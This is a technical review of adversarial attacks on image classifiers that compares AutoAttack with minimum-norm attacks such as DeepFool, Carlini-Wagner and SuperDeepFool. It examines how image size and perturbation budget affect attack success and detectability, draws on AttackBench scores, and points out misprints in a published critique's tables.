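Doubling an image's width and height doubles √*d*, so it should help the attack as much as doubling ε. The success rates on CelebA-HQ follow this rule closely. Each row of the next table groups image sizes and budgets with the same ε√*d*, the largest possible ℓ2 length of a perturbation. The entries are attack success rates in per cent, with the ℓ∞ budget in brackets.

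| Largest ℓ2 length | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10.91 (0.5/255) | | |
| 0.22 | 27.70 (1/255) | 28.14 (0.5/255) | |
| 0.43 | 68.26 (2/255) | 69.94 (1/255) | 61.98 (0.5/255) |
| 0.87 | 99.43 (4/255) | 99.31 (2/255) | 98.02 (1/255) |

ImageNet leaves little room for such a trend. At 0.5/255 the success rates are 92.78%, 98.40% and 98.47%. (The critique prints 100% for the last of these, but the ASRDs in the same row imply 98.47%, a figure that appears in the row for 2/255.)

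The group's earlier workshop study, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021), found that AutoAttack at 0.5/255 fooled a CIFAR-10 network on only 12.3% of images but a full-size ImageNet network on 96.9%, and left the reason as an open question. Image size can't be the main reason, since the critique reports a rate of 92.78% on ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. The number of classes is a more likely cause. At 32 pixels, the attack's success rates in the critique are 10.91% with four classes, 23.14% with ten, 38.97% with a hundred and 92.78% with a thousand, although these datasets differ in other ways too. Comparisons between single networks also need some caution, because the two studies' CIFAR-10 rates, 12.3% and 23.14%, differ even though the networks have the same design.

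### Is it the number of pixels or the network?

Larger images aren't necessarily harder to protect. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers pictures of handwritten digits, enlarged by copying each pixel into a block of *b* × *b* identical pixels. A classifier for the enlarged pictures could average each block back into one pixel and apply the best classifier for the small pictures. The best possible per-pixel robustness is therefore the same at both sizes.

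Networks trained in the ordinary way don't achieve this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with very similar structures at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew in proportion to √*d* and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect and eventually removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. The budget needed to fool RobustBench's leading models may therefore shrink more slowly as images get larger than it did for the critique's undefended networks.

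Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this on real photographs and AI-generated pictures, which they shrank to between 64 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, each for one image size, some of them adversarially. For each image they looked for the smallest change that caused an error, measured as the mean squared change per value. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed to cause errors on 90% of images fell between 64 and 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. Larger images therefore needed smaller changes in this test, but the decline was slower than the factor of 39 that the √*d* rule would predict.

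They also examined a popular geometric explanation, that in a space with many dimensions nearly every point lies close to a boundary between classes. The proofs of this assume that each class spreads fairly evenly over the space. They found that each class in their data instead occupied a tiny region, whose share of the space shrank as the images grew, so the proofs didn't apply. They left open whether the cause lies in the geometry and the data or in the design of the networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally declines with input size, but that very small inputs are also less robust under most attacks.

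### Two different rates

When image size goes from 32 to 128 pixels, the ε needed to fool an undefended network falls to about a quarter under the √*d* rule, while the ε that keeps a perturbation equally hard to detect falls only to a half under the simple noise model. An attack that always uses 8/255 therefore becomes easier to detect as images grow, but one that uses only the ε it needs should become harder to detect. The resolution effect in the critique comes from holding ε fixed, so any attack that uses up a fixed ℓ∞ budget would show it.

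RobustBench partly adjusts for image size by using 4/255 for ImageNet. At 224 pixels, this still allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, 3.5 times the CIFAR-10 value. A budget of about 3/255 at that size would match CIFAR-10 in detectability under the noise model, and about 1.1/255 would match it in ℓ2 length.

### Does the trend continue on full-size images?

The critique tests images only up to 128 pixels wide, which is well short of high resolution. The CelebA-HQ originals are 1,024 pixels wide and have 64 times as many values. ImageNet is harder for this detector than CIFAR-10 even at the same size. At 32 pixels, the critique's F1 scores are 79.8 for ImageNet and 96.3 for CIFAR-10. The workshop study's image-only forest also scored lower on full-size ImageNet (87.1) than on CIFAR-10 (98.2), but this doesn't show that perturbations are harder to detect on larger images. Within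 ImageNet, the critique's F1 rises with image size, from 79.8 to 81.4 and then 85.5. The workshop study's 87.1 fits this trend, although it comes from a different network.

The size of the training set may limit the detector's performance. The image-only version receives 3,072 numbers per image at 32 pixels and 49,152 at 128, but Lorenz and colleagues trained it on about 1,200 attacked images at both sizes. In the workshop study, they suspected that the feature-map forest was overfitting on ImageNet for this reason, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in its training images. Logistic regression scored an F1 of 96.7 there, compared with the forest's 90.4.

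The change of dataset also affects AutoAttack's four attacks differently. With logistic regression, the image-only detector's F1 for APGD with cross-entropy fell from 94 on CIFAR-10 to 82 on ImageNet, while its F1 for FAB stayed at 60. Square was easier to detect on ImageNet, with F1 rising from 64 to 78 for the image-only detector and from 75 to 92 for the one using feature maps.

With newer detectors, AutoAttack's perturbations are not consistently easier to detect on larger images. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested five detectors that need no attacked images for training, each on three networks. For AutoAttack at 8/255, F1 was higher on a six-class subset of ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in 12 of the 15 combinations. On 256-pixel photographs of mammals, it was higher than on CIFAR-10 in only 6. For one detector, which checks whether classifiers attached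 to several layers agree, F1 rose from 67.1 on CIFAR-10 to 99.4 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. For feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions for an image and a simplified copy of it, F1 fell from 66.5 to 10.2 with a VGG-16. The choice of detector and network can outweigh any general effect of image size.

*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024), a follow-up by the critique's first author, comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tests a detector based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on ImageNet images attacked with PGD at 1/255. Accuracy rose from 93.15% at 224 pixels to 97.95% at 512, while the miss rate fell from 5.0% to 1.5% and the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 2.6%. The paper calls the variation minimal but notes the upward tendency. The test used PGD rather than APGD, but the two attacks are closely related.

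The best recent detectors work well on both large and small images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports accuracies and AUCs typically between 0.98 and 0.99 against six attacks on ImageNet. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.910 to 0.999 for AutoAttack on three datasets of small images. When a detector already does this well on small images, larger images can't improve its results much.

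None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of pixels. Each size or dataset in the critique has its own network, and shrinking a photograph also changes its texture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so a perturbation of the same size probably stands out more against the smoother image. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* avoids the change in texture by cropping images instead of shrinking them. Researchers could do the same here by attacking 128-pixel images, cutting 32-pixel patches from the results, and training one detector on the patches and another on the whole images. The attack, the network and the texture would then be the same for both detectors, so any advantage for whole images would come from having more pixels.

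## Do smaller perturbations fool classifiers as often?

Smaller perturbations fool undefended networks as often as larger ones. In the critique's tests, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner fooled every network on 100% of images, as AutoAttack did at 8/255, and other studies found that such attacks usually need only a small part of the perturbation budget. Adversarially trained networks are much harder to fool with small perturbations. Even when a smaller perturbation works, finding it usually doesn't change a model's robust accuracy, because that score depends only on whether any perturbation within the budget causes an error.

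### How much change is enough?

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. It chooses the correct class if the total is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the image's total is 0.1.

If an attack moves every value by δ in the harmful direction, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × δ = 30.72δ. The classifier makes a mistake once δ exceeds 0.1/30.72 = 0.0033, or 0.83/255. An attack that uses the whole budget of 8/255 moves each value 9.6 times as far as necessary and lowers the total from 0.1 to about −0.86. APGD with cross-entropy keeps this perturbation rather than one that brings the total just below zero, because the larger perturbation gives a higher loss.

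Lorenz and colleagues, who make this criticism, ran AutoAttack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets. The attack fooled the network on 23.14% of images at 0.5/255, 56.39% at 1/255, 94.41% at 2/255 and 100% at 4/255. The usual budget is 8/255, so an eighth of it was enough for more than half of the images.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed an attack that treats the network as linear, one step at a time. For a classifier that really is linear, with score f and gradient ∇f, the shortest path to the boundary in ℓ2 runs along the gradient, and a single step reaches it:

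x ← x − f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖² · ∇f(x)

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. In the example above it is 0.1 / (0.01 × √3,072) = 0.18, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation that changes every input value by 8/255.

A real network has curved decision boundaries and usually more than two classes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the multiclass version of DeepFool, which repeats three steps until the network's prediction changes.

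1. For every wrong class k, it estimates the distance to the boundary as |f_k − f_0| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_0‖, where f_0 is the score of the correct class.
2. It picks the class with the shortest estimated distance and sets w = ∇f_k − ∇f_0 for that class.
3. It moves the image by |f_k − f_0| / ‖w‖² · w, which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear.

DeepFool's linear approximation can make it move an input further than necessary. Suppose a classifier has one input x and the score 1 − x², which puts the boundary at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so DeepFool predicts a boundary at 1.25 and moves there. The attack then stops because the classification has changed, but it has moved 0.75 when 0.5 would have been enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation for a linear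 classifier but offers no such guarantee for a neural network.

### Carlini-Wagner, FAB and related attacks

Carlini and Wagner introduced their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), with versions for three norms. The ℓ2 version, which Lorenz and colleagues used, looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z_correct(x′) − highest Z of any wrong class(x′), 0)

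The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is the correct class's lead in the network's scores Z, and it drops to zero once the network is wrong. The constant c sets how much weight the lead gets relative to the size. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how a search over c finds the closest adversarial example.

The linear example shows why the search is necessary. A perturbation of ℓ2 length s in the most harmful direction leaves a lead of 0.1 − 0.554s, so the attack minimises s² + c(0.1 − 0.554s) as long as the lead is positive. The minimum is at s = 0.277c, which reaches the boundary, 0.18 away, when c is about 0.65. If c is smaller, the classifier still gets the resulting image right. Lorenz and colleagues start at c = 0.001 and use a binary search to find the smallest c that produces an error. The attack is slow because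 it has to solve a new minimisation problem for each c.

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, builds on DeepFool. Both use gradients to approximate the nearby decision boundary and project onto that approximation, but FAB also pulls the search back towards the original image. It doesn't need a constant like c.

Comparisons often include two other attacks. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) projects the perturbation onto a ball of a given ℓ2 radius and adjusts the radius as it goes. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends DDN to other norms.

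### SuperDeepFool

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) starts from the fact that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools a classifier ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations often do neither. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, most of them still fooled the model when shortened to a little over 90% of their length, so DeepFool had gone past the boundary.

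DeepFool's direction was further off. The measure was the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image, which is 1 when the perturbation crosses the decision boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a WideResNet-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost parallel to the boundary.

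SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with an added projection. It first runs DeepFool until the network makes a mistake at some point x̃. It then computes w, the difference between the gradients of the new class and the correct class at x̃, and moves to

x ← x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖²) · w

where x₀ is the original image. This keeps only the part of the perturbation that points straight across the boundary. If DeepFool moved 3 units in that direction and 4 units sideways, for example, its perturbation had length 5, and the projection cuts it to 3. The shorter perturbation may no longer fool the network, in which case DeepFool runs again from the new point. SuperDeepFool stops when the projected image itself causes an error. It raised the cosine to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the WideResNet.

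### How small are the perturbations?

On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, SuperDeepFool found a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.10, compared with DeepFool's 0.15, but needed 32 gradient computations per image instead of 14. The next table gives the median ℓ2 perturbations that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found on larger networks, which are WideResNet-28-10s for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s for ImageNet. The last column counts gradient computations per image on the undefended CIFAR-10 network.

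| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | not given | 0.31 | 1.36 | 14 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 1.68 | 0.21 | 1.17 | 90,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 1.53 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 1.83 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 100 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 1.66 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 100 |
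| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 25 |

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median perturbation is almost three times as long as SuperDeepFool's, although a second table in the same paper lists DeepFool at 0.19 on that type of network. With either figure, both methods are well below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. SuperDeepFool's median is the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which fits the previous section's rule that the ℓ2 length needed to fool a classifier stays about constant as images grow.

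Saving an image could undo much of a perturbation this small, because ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 length of 0.09 changes each value by 0.4 of a step in a CIFAR-10 image and by 0.06 of a step in a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. Real perturbations are uneven and change some values by more than the average, but success rates on unrounded images probably overstate how often the smallest perturbations would work in practice.

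### Comparing the two kinds of attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on the same scale. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, they ran it repeatedly with different budgets. In ℓ∞, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between them. If the nearest error the attack can find is at 2.6/255, the search tries 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 3/255, 2.5/255 and so on. After ten runs, it has narrowed the distance to within about 0.02/255.

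They then scored each attack by its "optimality", which compares its robustness curve with that of the best attack. The "best attack" is a composite that takes, for each image, the shortest distance that any of the tested attacks found. The score is

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the network's clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's robustness curve, and A* is the area under the composite's curve. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the composite breaks every image. An attack that matches the composite on every image scores 1, and one that finds no errors up to ε₀ scores 0. The published tables multiply the score by 100.

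If a test has two correctly classified images, and the composite needs 1 colour step for one and 3 for the other, then ε₀ is 3 and A* is 2, the average of the two distances. An attack that needs 1.5 and 4 steps on the same images has an area of (1.5 + 3)/2 = 2.25. The 4 counts as 3 because the curve stops at ε₀. The attack's optimality is (3 − 2.25)/(3 − 2) = 0.75, or 75 in the tables. Without a budget limit, the composite and the attack would both have a success rate of 100%.

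The next table gives the ℓ∞ scores on three of AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks. C1 is RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10, C5 is an adversarially trained network, and C4 uses k-winners-take-all, the defence that masks the network's gradients. The implementations of Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool come from the software libraries AdvLib and Foolbox, and the other attacks use their inventors' own code.

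| Attack | Undefended (C1) | Adversarially trained (C5) | k-winners-take-all (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | 99.5 | 99.8 | 94.7 |
| APGD | 99.0 | 98.4 | 93.2 |
| FMN | 97.0 | 98.7 | 81.1 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 0.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 61.0 | 94.9 | 81.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.0 | 59.7 | 0.9 |

Targeted APGD, a fixed-budget attack, found smaller ℓ∞ perturbations than DeepFool on all three networks. The large perturbations in the critique don't show that APGD can't find small ones, because it found them when AttackBench varied the budget. Across all five CIFAR-10 networks, the two versions of APGD ranked first and second in ℓ∞, and in ℓ2 they were level with DDN or just behind it.

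Carlini-Wagner scored low on C1 only in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, the norm Lorenz and colleagues chose, Foolbox's version of the attack scored 95.8 on the same network, close to targeted APGD's 98.9, while DeepFool again scored 67.

The scores also depend on the software. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97 in ℓ∞ with AdvLib's code but 39.1 with the original code, and Cinà and colleagues observed that the first used the DLR loss and the second cross-entropy. One score for C1 looks wrong. The TorchAttacks version of APGD is listed at 66, almost the same as DeepFool, but it succeeded on only 5.2% of images, the share that the network misclassifies without any attack, so the formula should give it about 0. DeepFool's 67 is more reliable because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also found that its perturbations were much larger than necessary on undefended networks.

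### What does a 100% success rate mean?

Every attack in the AttackBench table had a success rate above 90% on all three networks, because Cinà and colleagues counted successes at any distance. FAB succeeded on 97.4% of images on the k-winners-take-all network, but its perturbations were so large that they were nearly worthless by the optimality measure, on which it scored 0.8. When Croce and Hein tested the same defence with a budget of about 8/255, FAB fooled the network on none of the images.

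The critique compares success rates that may not share the same limit on perturbation size. AutoAttack reached 100% within its budget of 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues report no perturbation sizes for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner and mention no limit on them, so the 100% for those attacks may mean only that they caused an error at some perturbation size. The median sizes reported in SuperDeepFool suggest that most of these perturbations were small, at least on undefended networks.

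A perturbation that is small in ℓ2 can still exceed an ℓ∞ limit. DeepFool's perturbations have a median ℓ2 length of 0.26. A perturbation of that length stays within 8/255 if it is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, but if it were divided equally among only 50 of them, each would change by more than 9/255. A comparison with AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore has to measure the other attacks' perturbations in ℓ∞ too.

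Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack that does well at one perturbation budget ε can do badly at another, so a success rate measured at a single ε can't rank attacks in general.

### Why smaller perturbations rarely change the score

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less, so it doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation an attack returns.

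In the linear example, DeepFool would stop near 0.83/255, while APGD could go up to 8/255. Both perturbations are within the 8/255 limit, so the image counts as broken in either case. Replacing APGD's image with DeepFool's would make the perturbation almost ten times smaller without changing the robust accuracy.

A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner lowers the measured robust accuracy only if it finds an error within the budget on an image that AutoAttack failed to break. All three attacks defeated the critique's undefended networks. Because AutoAttack broke every image at 8/255, these results can't show that DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner would be a stricter test of robust accuracy.

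For robust accuracy, this answers the objection that AutoAttack's perturbations are unnecessarily large, but the objection remains for a system with a detector.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, with targeted APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, on 1,000 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two attacks fooled the network on nearly the same images, so SuperDeepFool found at most a handful of errors that targeted APGD missed. The difference can be larger on particular models. Replacing targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool in AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points on two of six adversarially trained networks.

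### Adversarially trained networks

Small perturbations fool adversarially trained networks less often than undefended ones. In the table of ℓ2 perturbations, every median for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is more than twice the usual budget of 0.5, so each attack would succeed on fewer than half of the images at that budget. SuperDeepFool's median was 13 times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the undefended one, at 1.19 compared with 0.09.

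The Carlini-Wagner attack can fail on most images. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it on a network trained to be provably robust on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It fooled this network on 4.63% of images, even with 90,000 gradient computations for each. It had fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 99.80%. DeepFool fooled the robust network on 93.4% of images, but with a median ℓ2 perturbation of 5.31. SuperDeepFool fooled it on every image, with a median of 1.37.

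Minimum-norm attacks can be compared directly with AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples from DDN. The paper reports median ℓ∞ perturbations on this network, in colour steps of 1/255, of 11.0 for DeepFool, 9.7 for FAB, 8.9 for FMN and 6.9 for an ℓ∞ version of SuperDeepFool. Only SuperDeepFool's median is below 8, so the other three attacks would fail on more than half of the images at a limit of 8/255.

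AutoAttack did better on what appears to be the same network. It reduced accuracy from 89.1% on clean images to 45% at 6/255 and 29.6% at 8/255. It therefore broke almost half of the correctly classified images at 6/255, which is smaller than any of the four medians. So on this network the fixed-budget ensemble was better than the minimum-norm attacks even at finding small perturbations. The two tests may have used different images, but DeepFool's median is so much larger that this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

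The result for another network in the same ℓ∞ comparison is harder to interpret. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation was 4.8/255 on this network, which comes from the paper that introduced the 2018 adversarial training method. In Croce and Hein's table, AutoAttack left 44.04% of images correctly classified at 8/255 on the 2018 model. If the two networks are the same, SuperDeepFool would break clearly more images than AutoAttack at that budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't report AutoAttack's result on their copy, so this remains unconfirmed.

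DeepFool's perturbations are much larger on adversarially trained networks than on undefended ones, but they are proportionally closer to the smallest known perturbations. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median perturbation was 3.4 times the size of SuperDeepFool's for the undefended ResNet-50 and 1.7 times for the adversarially trained one. Curvature probably explains much of this difference. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature as how quickly a network's gradient changes near an image, relative to the gradient's length. It averaged 74 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 4.3 for the DDN-trained one. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation, which is more accurate when curvature is lower.

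### What the distances add

Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at one perturbation budget even if one takes larger perturbations to fool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks without adversarial examples, one with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region of a feature map, and one without. Both networks had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, but SuperDeepFool's median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.21 with pooling and 0.16 without, so the network with pooling was somewhat harder to fool.

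AutoAttack shows the same difference at a smaller budget of 2/255, where it left 17.2% of images correctly classified with pooling and 1.1% without. The difference didn't appear at 8/255 because that budget is far too large for undefended networks. Running AutoAttack at several budgets reveals it but takes more computation.

A weak minimum-norm attack can also exaggerate a difference in robustness. DeepFool's median perturbation norm was 0.90 with pooling and 0.40 without, which would suggest that pooling more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. With SuperDeepFool the increase is about 30%, so part of the apparent gain measured with DeepFool came from that attack doing worse on the network with pooling.

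## Is it AutoAttack or its budget that makes the images detectable?

The images are detectable mostly because of the budget. On CIFAR-10, lowering AutoAttack's ε from 8/255 to 0.5/255 cut the image-only random forest's accuracy from 96% to 53%, little better than guessing. But at 0.5/255 AutoAttack fooled the network on fewer than a quarter of images. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner fooled it on all of them, and the detector still did little better than chance. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack performs worse than other attacks when a detector is used, even with the best choice of ε. Their results support this for the feature-map detector, but not always for the image-only one.

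### What happens as the budget shrinks

Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their undefended networks at five budgets. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for the image-only forest. The false-alarm rates are calculated from F1 scores and miss rates, as before.

| Budget | Network fooled (ASR) | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct verdicts | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
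| 8/255 | 100.00 | 100.0 | 7.7 | 96.2 | 0.00 |
| 4/255 | 100.00 | 99.7 | 16.3 | 91.7 | 0.33 |
| 2/255 | 94.41 | 89.7 | 28.0 | 80.8 | 9.75 |
| 1/255 | 56.39 | 73.7 | 38.0 | 67.8 | 14.85 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14 | 58.7 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 9.56 |

At 8/255, AutoAttack always fools the network, but the detector catches every image. At 0.5/255, the detector hardly distinguishes attacked images from clean ones, but the attack works on only 23% of images, so the ASRD can't exceed 23%. Of the five budgets, 1/255 gives the highest ASRD, about 15%, which is far below DeepFool's 53% and Carlini-Wagner's 43%.

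The next table extends the comparison to all eight image sets. For AutoAttack, it shows the highest ASRD across the five budgets, with the corresponding budget in brackets, measured in colour steps. Both detectors use random forests.

| Images | Image-only: AutoAttack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Feature-map: AutoAttack | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.85 (1) | 53.33 | 42.67 | 18.79 (1) | 47.00 | 40.67 |
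| CIFAR-100 | 17.18 (1) | 46.00 | 10.33 | 14.49 (1) | 54.00 | 55.00 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 48.84 (1) | 53.00 | 48.33 | 17.01 (0.5) | 52.00 | 51.33 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 54.64 (1) | 48.33 | 46.00 | 24.28 (0.5) | 52.67 | 58.33 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 47.33 (1) | 51.67 | 41.33 | 13.79 (0.5) | 46.67 | 53.33 |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 37.46 (4) | 52.00 | 52.33 | 31.86 (2) | 49.33 | 40.67 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 45.68 (2) | 55.00 | 47.33 | 31.45 (2) | 51.33 | 57.00 |
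| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 53.67 (2) | 46.67 | 49.00 | 40.51 (1) | 56.33 | 51.00 |

AutoAttack scores lower than both other attacks on every image set when tested against the feature-map forest. Against the image-only forest, it scores higher than both on ImageNet at 64 pixels and CelebA-HQ at 128 pixels.

Despite those two wins, AutoAttack is best considered tied with the other attacks. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, the detector flagged 136 of the 300 AutoAttack images made at 1/255 and 137 of the 300 clean ones. For DeepFool it flagged 155 of each, and for Carlini-Wagner 162 of each. It did no better than chance in any of the three tests, and AutoAttack's ASRD is higher only because the detector flagged fewer images. At 1/255 AutoAttack fooled this network on 99.95% of images, so it matched the other attacks both at fooling the network and at avoiding the detector. The image-only forest was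 also close to chance against AutoAttack at 1/255 on the 32-pixel and 128-pixel versions of ImageNet.

Carlini-Wagner's 10.33% on CIFAR-100 is the earlier case of a detector that flagged nearly everything, so AutoAttack's higher figure there means nothing either.

The feature-map results for ImageNet don't show how AutoAttack performs with the best possible ε, because its ASRD was highest at the smallest ε tested and was still rising as ε shrank. At 64 pixels, reducing ε from 1/255 to 0.5/255 raised the ASRD from 5.67% to 24.28%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 99.95% to 98.40%. An even smaller ε might have raised the ASRD further.

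### Misprints in the published table

A few of the ASRD values printed in the critique don't equal the success rate multiplied by the miss rate, as they should. These errors don't change the conclusions above, but they could mislead anyone who copies the critique's figures.

The main results table supports the suspicion that the 8/255 and 4/255 rows for CelebA-HQ at 128 pixels are swapped. Its detection figures for AutoAttack at 8/255 are identical to those in the row labelled 4/255.

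In the CIFAR-10 row for 0.5/255, the image-only columns are in the wrong order. The printed ASRD for logistic regression is 47.33%, but ASRD can't exceed the attack's success rate, which is 23.14%. The 47.33% is the miss rate, and the ASRD is 10.95%. The table above uses the corrected order for the random forest. The printed value would make AutoAttack seem to nearly match DeepFool, whose ASRD against the same detector is 54.67%.

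For ImageNet at 128 pixels, the miss rates listed for the image-only forest are the same as those listed for logistic regression. The listed rate at 8/255 is 18.67%, but the ASRD of 0.67% and the success rate of 100% imply a miss rate of 0.67%.

### One budget for every image

Using the same ε for every image puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage against attacks that fit the perturbation to each image. Suppose fooling the network takes a change of half a colour step on one image and three steps on another, and a detector misses 50% of half-step perturbations and 20% of three-step ones. With ε at half a step, AutoAttack fools the network only on the first image, so its ASRD is 50% × 50% = 25%. With ε at three steps, it fools the network on both images, but the perturbation on the first is six times larger than necessary, and its ASRD is 20%. An attack that uses half a step on the first image and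 three on the second has an ASRD of 35%, the average of 50% and 20%.

The critique's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on 23.14% of images at 0.5/255, a further 33.25% at 1/255, 38.02% more at 2/255 and the last 5.59% at 4/255. If each group keeps the image-only forest's miss rate at its own budget, the combined ASRD is

0.2314 × 41.33 + 0.3325 × 26.33 + 0.3802 × 10.33 + 0.0559 × 0.33 = 22.3%

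The table shows the same calculation for the image sets where the success rate varied enough with the budget for fitting to matter. All figures are ASRDs in per cent.

| Images | Image-only: best single ε | ε fitted to each image (estimate) | DeepFool | Feature-map: best single ε | ε fitted to each image (estimate) | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 53.3 | 18.8 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
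| CIFAR-100 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 46.0 | 14.5 | 24.2 | 54.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 37.5 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 45.7 | 49.2 | 55.0 | 31.5 | 42.9 | 51.3 |

On the face images, fitting ε to each image brings AutoAttack's detectability close to DeepFool's against the image-only forest and removes more than half of the gap against the feature-map forest. A large gap remains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The estimate is crude because it combines detectors trained separately for each budget, with different false-alarm rates. A single detector would find a mixture of perturbation sizes harder to detect. The five budgets are also widely spaced, and an attack that could choose sizes between them would add less unnecessary perturbation.

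Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the norm. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, an AutoAttack perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.22. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median of 0.26 for DeepFool on a network of the same design. The lengths are similar, yet the image-only forest classified 68% of images correctly for AutoAttack and only 52% for DeepFool. The networks were trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but like the earlier results for Square, it suggests that detectability depends on a perturbation's shape as well as its size. An ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change to any colour value, so an attack can change every value by that amount without exceeding it. DeepFool, which measures distance in ℓ2, changes each value in proportion to its effect on the scores.

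### What a fairer comparison would look like

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) compared perturbation sizes in a way that was fairer to fixed-budget attacks. They ran each attack at several values of ε and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length was 0.60 for an ℓ2 version of PGD with 100 iterations per run, and 0.56 for Carlini-Wagner with a total of 100 gradient computations, far fewer than it normally uses. On ImageNet, the averages were 1.85 and 1.70. A fixed-budget attack can therefore produce perturbations nearly as small as Carlini-Wagner's, although PGD used more computation because of the repeated runs.

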